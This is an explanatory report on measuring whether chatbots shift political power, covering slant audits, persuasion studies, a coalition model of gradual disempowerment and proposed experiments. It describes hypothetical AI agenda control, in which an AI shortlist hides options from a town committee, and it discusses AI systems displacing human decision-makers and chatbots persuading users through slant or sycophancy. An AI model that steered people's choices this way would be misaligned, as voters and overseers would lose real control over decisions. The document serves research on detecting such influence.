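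| State media in training data | Latent persuasion | Governments that control the press | The answer in Chinese was kinder to China in 75% of pairs | Researchers | Readers' opinions |
| Chinese models abroad | Dependence | Chinese suppliers and their government | 49.3% of South Korean developers' new models build on Chinese ones | Developers and governments | Any concession to China |
| Fox News, 1996–2000 | A slanted channel | Republicans | 0.4–0.7 percentage points of the vote | Researchers, years later | Which broadcasts changed minds |

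Nobody can rank these effects by size, because the figures measure different things. The ChatGPT memory figure measures a change in text, the AI summaries figure measures a change in opinion, and the Fox News figure measures a change in votes.

A chatbot's answers can shift power only if they reach people, change what enough of them think or do, and push mostly in one direction. Audits measure the answers, and persuasion experiments measure how a conversation affects the people who have it, but none of the chatbot studies measured the effect on a whole electorate. The experiments during the US, Canadian and Polish campaigns measured voting intentions, which are not the same as votes, as David Rand cautions in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*. The study of AI jobs in US counties did use election results, but it concerned the labour market, not chatbots.

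Users spotted Grok's strangest replies because they were public and absurd. Researchers found the quieter effects all in the same way, by asking the same question under two conditions: with memory on and off, in Chinese and in English, or before and after an update. An ordinary user has no reason to do this, so a useful indicator has to include such a comparison.

### Decisive coalitions

Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure than a change in a chatbot's answers, because it concerns who makes decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises research priorities from *Gradual Disempowerment*. They include distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and finding the thresholds beyond which people lose critical influence. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators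 of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make this idea more exact in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation. The study draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its main concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who settle a matter if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and how many of those members are human.

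Suppose a town's planning committee has five human members and decides by majority. Any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI could reduce the members' power.

In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. For example, if the town automated part of the committee's work and abolished two seats, any two of the remaining three members could decide.

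In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. If the town gave two of the five seats to AI systems, only one of the ten minimal coalitions of three members would consist entirely of people, so the people could outvote the AI systems only if all three agreed. Two AI systems that voted together would need just one person to join them. With a third seat, the AI systems could decide alone.

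In AI agenda control, people still cast every vote, but an AI system influences which options they see. Suppose the town has four possible sites for new housing, and most members would prefer the one by the station. An AI system draws up a shortlist of two and leaves out the station site. The members then vote freely, four to one, for the riverside. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest pathway, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

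| Committee | Members in a minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions | Of these, only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, after two seats go | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Five people, AI shortlist | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The committee with the AI shortlist has the same numbers as the original one, so counting votes would not reveal the change. An analyst would also have to count the power to put a site on the list. On that count, no group of members could choose the station without the shortlisting system, so every coalition able to choose it would include an AI.

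In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A town would reach this state if it gave one AI system the final say on everything. A human committee that required unanimity would also fit, because its only minimal coalition is the whole committee. Analysts therefore can't treat the number of coalitions as a warning without also checking who belongs to them.

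Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive. These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from counting coalitions. For example, a town council that kept its legal authority and its trained planners could take back the final say at its next meeting.

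Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. The main difficulty will be establishing who actually makes the decisions. A committee's voting rules don't show this, because five members who approve whatever an AI recommends have the same formal power as five who read every application.

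### A public dashboard, and an objection to adoption figures

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public website that collects recent news and indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems. It presents them as a way to follow gradual disempowerment. Having these records in one place is useful, but growing influence can mean different things.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on LessWrong, objects that many proposed measures do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone writes software with AI, programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting more done. Likewise, two ministries would have the same adoption figure if each used AI to draft 90% of its letters. But officials in one might decide what they want to say and rewrite any draft that misses the point, while officials in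 the other sign whatever comes back.

The post suggests interviewing users, asking them whether they feel disempowered, and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. It also proposes sending the people who supervise AI examples they ought to reject, to see whether they are rubber-stamping. A commenter replied that such tests mostly catch the failures that testers expect, and would miss an official who spots a mistake but stays quiet for fear of liability.

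Asking people how they feel may not reveal a loss of agency they haven't noticed. Boudreaux, who studies lost agency, reports feeling more capable with AI in many ways, but treats that convenience as a possible warning sign.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) partly answers the objection by examining what happens in conversations instead of counting them. It looked for signs of disempowerment in real use of an AI assistant and found users who treated the AI as an authority, and others who seemed to use its complete scripts for personal decisions word for word. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time in user feedback data, but the cause is uncertain. The assistant may have changed, or different kinds of people may have left feedback. The study concerns individuals' decisions, so it does not measure a loss of political power. Researchers could apply the same method to conversations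 about voting or policy.

Another answer is to track outcomes as well as use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) has launched dashboards on AI and the economy. One tracks monthly employment using anonymised records from the payroll company ADP, so it can show job losses that a count of AI users would not. A political dashboard would need similar records of opinions, votes and official decisions.

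### Exposure

Surveys already measure how many people ask chatbots about politics, but their results vary widely. Surveys around the midterms found shares from 8% to 40%, and Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites others in which 10 to 15% of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections. In a February 2026 poll that Metaxa and Engler cite, 39% of US voters said they were at least somewhat likely to do so.

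Such questions also leave out much of people's political use of AI. In August, about 650,000 prompts a week concerned Republicans or Democrats and only about 40,000 concerned the midterms, according to Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, which draws on a collection of more than 150 million conversations.

The number of people who ask a chatbot about politics limits how far it can directly move average opinion. A steep rise in the share who say they do so, measured with the same survey question, would be a reason to look more closely, especially if it occurred among undecided voters or users of a single chatbot. It would not show that anyone's opinion had changed, because people may have moved from a search engine to a chatbot that tells them the same things, and people ask more political questions before an election.

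### Slant over time

More data exist on what chatbots say. AI Watchman records refusals, and an earlier project built a much larger archive during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Polityka's *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA* reports that researchers asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November. They published over 16 million answers. Some questions concerned stable facts, such as the main election dates, and others concerned the campaign, where answers should change with events.

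The models' answers sometimes changed overnight on many questions at once. On 3 September, models from Anthropic and OpenAI changed their answers about polls and election predictions in a similar way. The researchers suspect that both companies had adjusted their safeguards to be more neutral, but could not confirm it.

The most worrying change would be a lasting shift towards one party in a popular chatbot's answers, across many unrelated topics and with nothing in the news to explain it. Questions about stable facts help to detect this, because new events cannot explain a change in those answers. The change may still be a correction, since a chatbot that stops repeating a falsehood popular with one party will appear to move towards the other. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI, found that the answers voters get were becoming more accurate, though still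 incomplete and inconsistent.

Random variation in a model's answers can also look like political slant. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. If a model favours each side of an issue half the time, 20 answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so researchers can detect only large changes from a single question. Averaging over 100 questions reduces the error to about one point, if the answers vary independently. Testing on this scale soon becomes expensive. Asking ten models about 400 topics in five languages, 20 times each, takes 400,000 prompts per round, or nearly 21 million a year if researchers do it weekly.

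### Opinion after a model update

A change in answers matters more if users' opinions follow it. Researchers could survey people who use a chatbot before and after an update, and compare them with users of chatbots that did not change:

estimated effect = change among users of the updated chatbot − change among other users.

If support for rent control rises from 50% to 53% in the first group and from 50% to 52% in the second, the estimated effect is the difference, one percentage point. The second group's increase reflects whatever else happened in those weeks, such as a rise in rents.

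Companies announce many of their chatbot updates, auditors have found some of the others, and pollsters regularly ask about policy. None of the studies in these cases combined this information by asking the same people what they thought before and after a chatbot they used had changed. The clearest warning sign would be opinion moving in the same direction as the chatbot's answers, but only on the topics where those answers had changed.

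But users of different chatbots may react differently to the same news, particularly if one product attracts more conservatives. An update can also drive some users away, as a sudden shift to the right might do to left-wing users of Grok. The average opinion of the remaining users will then change even if nobody has changed their mind. And if rival companies adjust their models on the same day, as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done in September 2024, there is no longer a comparison group.

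### Users and matched non-users

Researchers could also track the political views of chatbot users and compare them with those of non-users of the same age, education, region and past vote. Surveys such as Pew's already ask who uses chatbots, but researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before some of them became users. A gap in views that opened only after people started using a chatbot, and that was widest among the heaviest users, would be a warning. It would be more convincing if users' views had moved in the direction of the chatbot's known slant.

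A gap can also grow because different people have become users. Suppose users average 54 on a 100-point scale and non-users average 50. Half of the non-users average 54 and the other half 46. If the first half start using chatbots, users still average 54, but the remaining non-users average 46. The gap has doubled from four points to eight without anyone changing their mind. Keeping people in the groups they started in avoids this error but does not solve the problem of spillover.

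### Concentration among suppliers

Evertune reports that between 70% and 85% of the people who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT, with Gemini a distant second. These figures come from one company's data, and AI developers would have more complete data.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) explains why such figures matter for systems that act on people's behalf. Choices that millions of people used to make separately could in effect pass to a few models. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but not an AI system, and they may not learn why the system acted as it did.

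A high market share alone is weak evidence of a problem, because people may prefer the product. It becomes more worrying if users find it harder to leave, for instance because a rival cannot import what their chatbot has stored about them. Market shares can also make a market look more diverse than it is. Ten local chatbots that run on the same version of Qwen would count as ten suppliers, and *IssueBench* found that even unrelated models had very similar slants on most issues. Investigators would need to know which model each product runs on and how similar the products' answers are.

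### Officials' reliance on AI drafts

Ministries could record how often their staff use AI to draft laws, benefit decisions or replies to citizens. RAND suggests looking at how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. Agencies would have to collect most of this data themselves.

A falling override rate can be good or bad news. Suppose officials used to reject 20% of an AI system's drafts and now reject 5%. If the share of faulty drafts also fell from 20% to 5%, the officials may be catching every mistake. If 20% are still faulty, at least three-quarters of the faulty drafts are getting through. Supervisors could find out by planting a few faulty drafts and counting how many the officials reject. If that number fell as officials got less time and the AI got more tasks, it would be a serious warning.

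An AI system's title is less informative. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* covers Diella, an AI system that Albania calls a minister. For RAND's model, it matters whether Diella can make any decision that human ministers could not overrule, and whether they ever overrule it. An AI system with no title could have more influence if it wrote the summary that every minister read before a vote.

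### The ability to return to human work

An institution that can do without AI has more power to reject it. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which depends on keeping people with the necessary expertise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it, so temporary delegation does not count as permanent disempowerment. A ministry that relies heavily on AI but could manage without it is safer than its current use suggests.

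*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) advises the US Department of the Air Force to plan for the loss of analysts' skills as it adopts AI, for example by building datasets to train analysts. Skill loss could also spread beyond individual employers, according to an economic model that MIT describes. When AI gives people very accurate answers, they have less reason to learn for themselves, and that learning maintains the knowledge everyone shares. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave society better off, but highly accurate AI can push shared knowledge below a tipping point. This result is theoretical, and nobody has located such a tipping point in a real society.

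A benefits office could test its dependence on AI with a drill in which it switches off the system for a week and measures delays and errors. Some decline would be normal, as with the loss of any useful tool. Most accountants would work more slowly without spreadsheets. It would be more alarming if staff could not decide urgent cases at all, if each year's drill went worse than the last, or if the office had stopped training anyone to do the work. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave its users an unplanned test of this kind, although they could still turn to other models.

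### A stronger design

No single indicator could prove that chatbots had shifted power, because each has an innocent explanation. An experiment that combined several indicators could rule out many of these explanations.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes one such experiment, which nobody has yet run. It would randomly assign 600 to 900 adults to three groups for six months. One would get free access to a chatbot with its ordinary settings. Another would get the same chatbot, instructed to present several perspectives and separate facts from values. The third would get no access to it. At the start, after three months and at the end, participants would answer questions about policies and their feelings towards each party.

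If the ordinary chatbot made people more extreme and the balanced one did not, sycophancy would be a likely cause. If both made people less hostile to the other party, conversations with chatbots might work somewhat like deliberation. The proposal acknowledges some practical problems, such as that participants in the third group might use other chatbots and that people given access to a chatbot might hardly use it.

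It would also be too small to detect some plausible effects. With 200 to 300 people per group, a simple comparison at the end could reliably detect differences of about 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations. Switching on X's feed algorithm moved opinion by only 0.12 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,090 people per group. Adjusting for participants' opinions at the start would reduce that to about 390 if their first and last answers had a correlation of 0.8. But if only half of those with access used the chatbot, the average effect would halve and the experiment would need four times as many people.

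A company could improve on this by randomly assigning versions of a model instead of access. When it released an update, it could keep a random group of consenting users on the old version for a few months. Everyone would still have a chatbot, so fewer people would look for another one. The company would not have to slant anything for the experiment, because it was releasing the update anyway. Assigning versions by town or household would reduce spillover but require more participants.

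Before a new version of a model is released, auditors would save the old and new versions' answers to a fixed set of questions and publish a prediction. Suppose the new version gave more arguments for rent control but had not changed on speed limits. The auditors might predict that after three months, support for rent control would be one to three points higher among its users than among users of the old version, with no difference on speed limits. If a large enough survey found no difference on rent control either, that would be evidence against an effect of this size.

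Registering the prediction first also stops researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards. If they tested 100 topics with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about five would appear to show an effect even if the update had none. The survey should continue after everyone has received the new version, to see whether the difference lasts. In countries where turnout records are public, researchers could also check whether participants voted.

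### Who would supply the data

AI companies would have to provide the most information. Researchers would need to know which version of an AI system each consenting participant used and when, and any changes to its system prompts, memory and search. Pollsters would supply survey data on people's opinions, and government agencies would supply records of how their staff used AI.

Companies have little reason to volunteer this information. In May 2026, the *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election*, published by the Office of Rep. Lawler, asked them which data they train on, how they correct biased information about candidates, and whether they had audited their models' answers. Replies to such letters can be informative, but they can't replace continuous records. ADP's cooperation with Stanford shows that a private company can supply sensitive data in a form researchers can use. Metaxa and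 Engler also want legislators to protect independent auditors, because some social media companies have sued researchers.

The data would be unusually sensitive, since they would link people's political opinions to what they ask AI in private. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, participants in the Princeton audit before the midterms read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software then removed further sensitive details. The proposal for a six-month experiment goes further, since researchers would normally record only the topics of conversations, store names separately, and let participants stop the recording at any time.

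These protections limit what researchers can learn. If they see only that someone asked about immigration, they cannot tell what the chatbot replied, and participants may hide the answers that reveal most about their politics. As a compromise, software on the participant's device could score each reply for slant and send only the score. Participants would still have to trust the software, and researchers could not go back and check a disputed score.

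Even anonymous records of which answers changed which kinds of people's minds could be misused. They would help researchers detect influence, but they would also help a campaign or a company exert it. Access to individual records would therefore need strict limits. Only group averages should be made public, and the data should not be used to train models.
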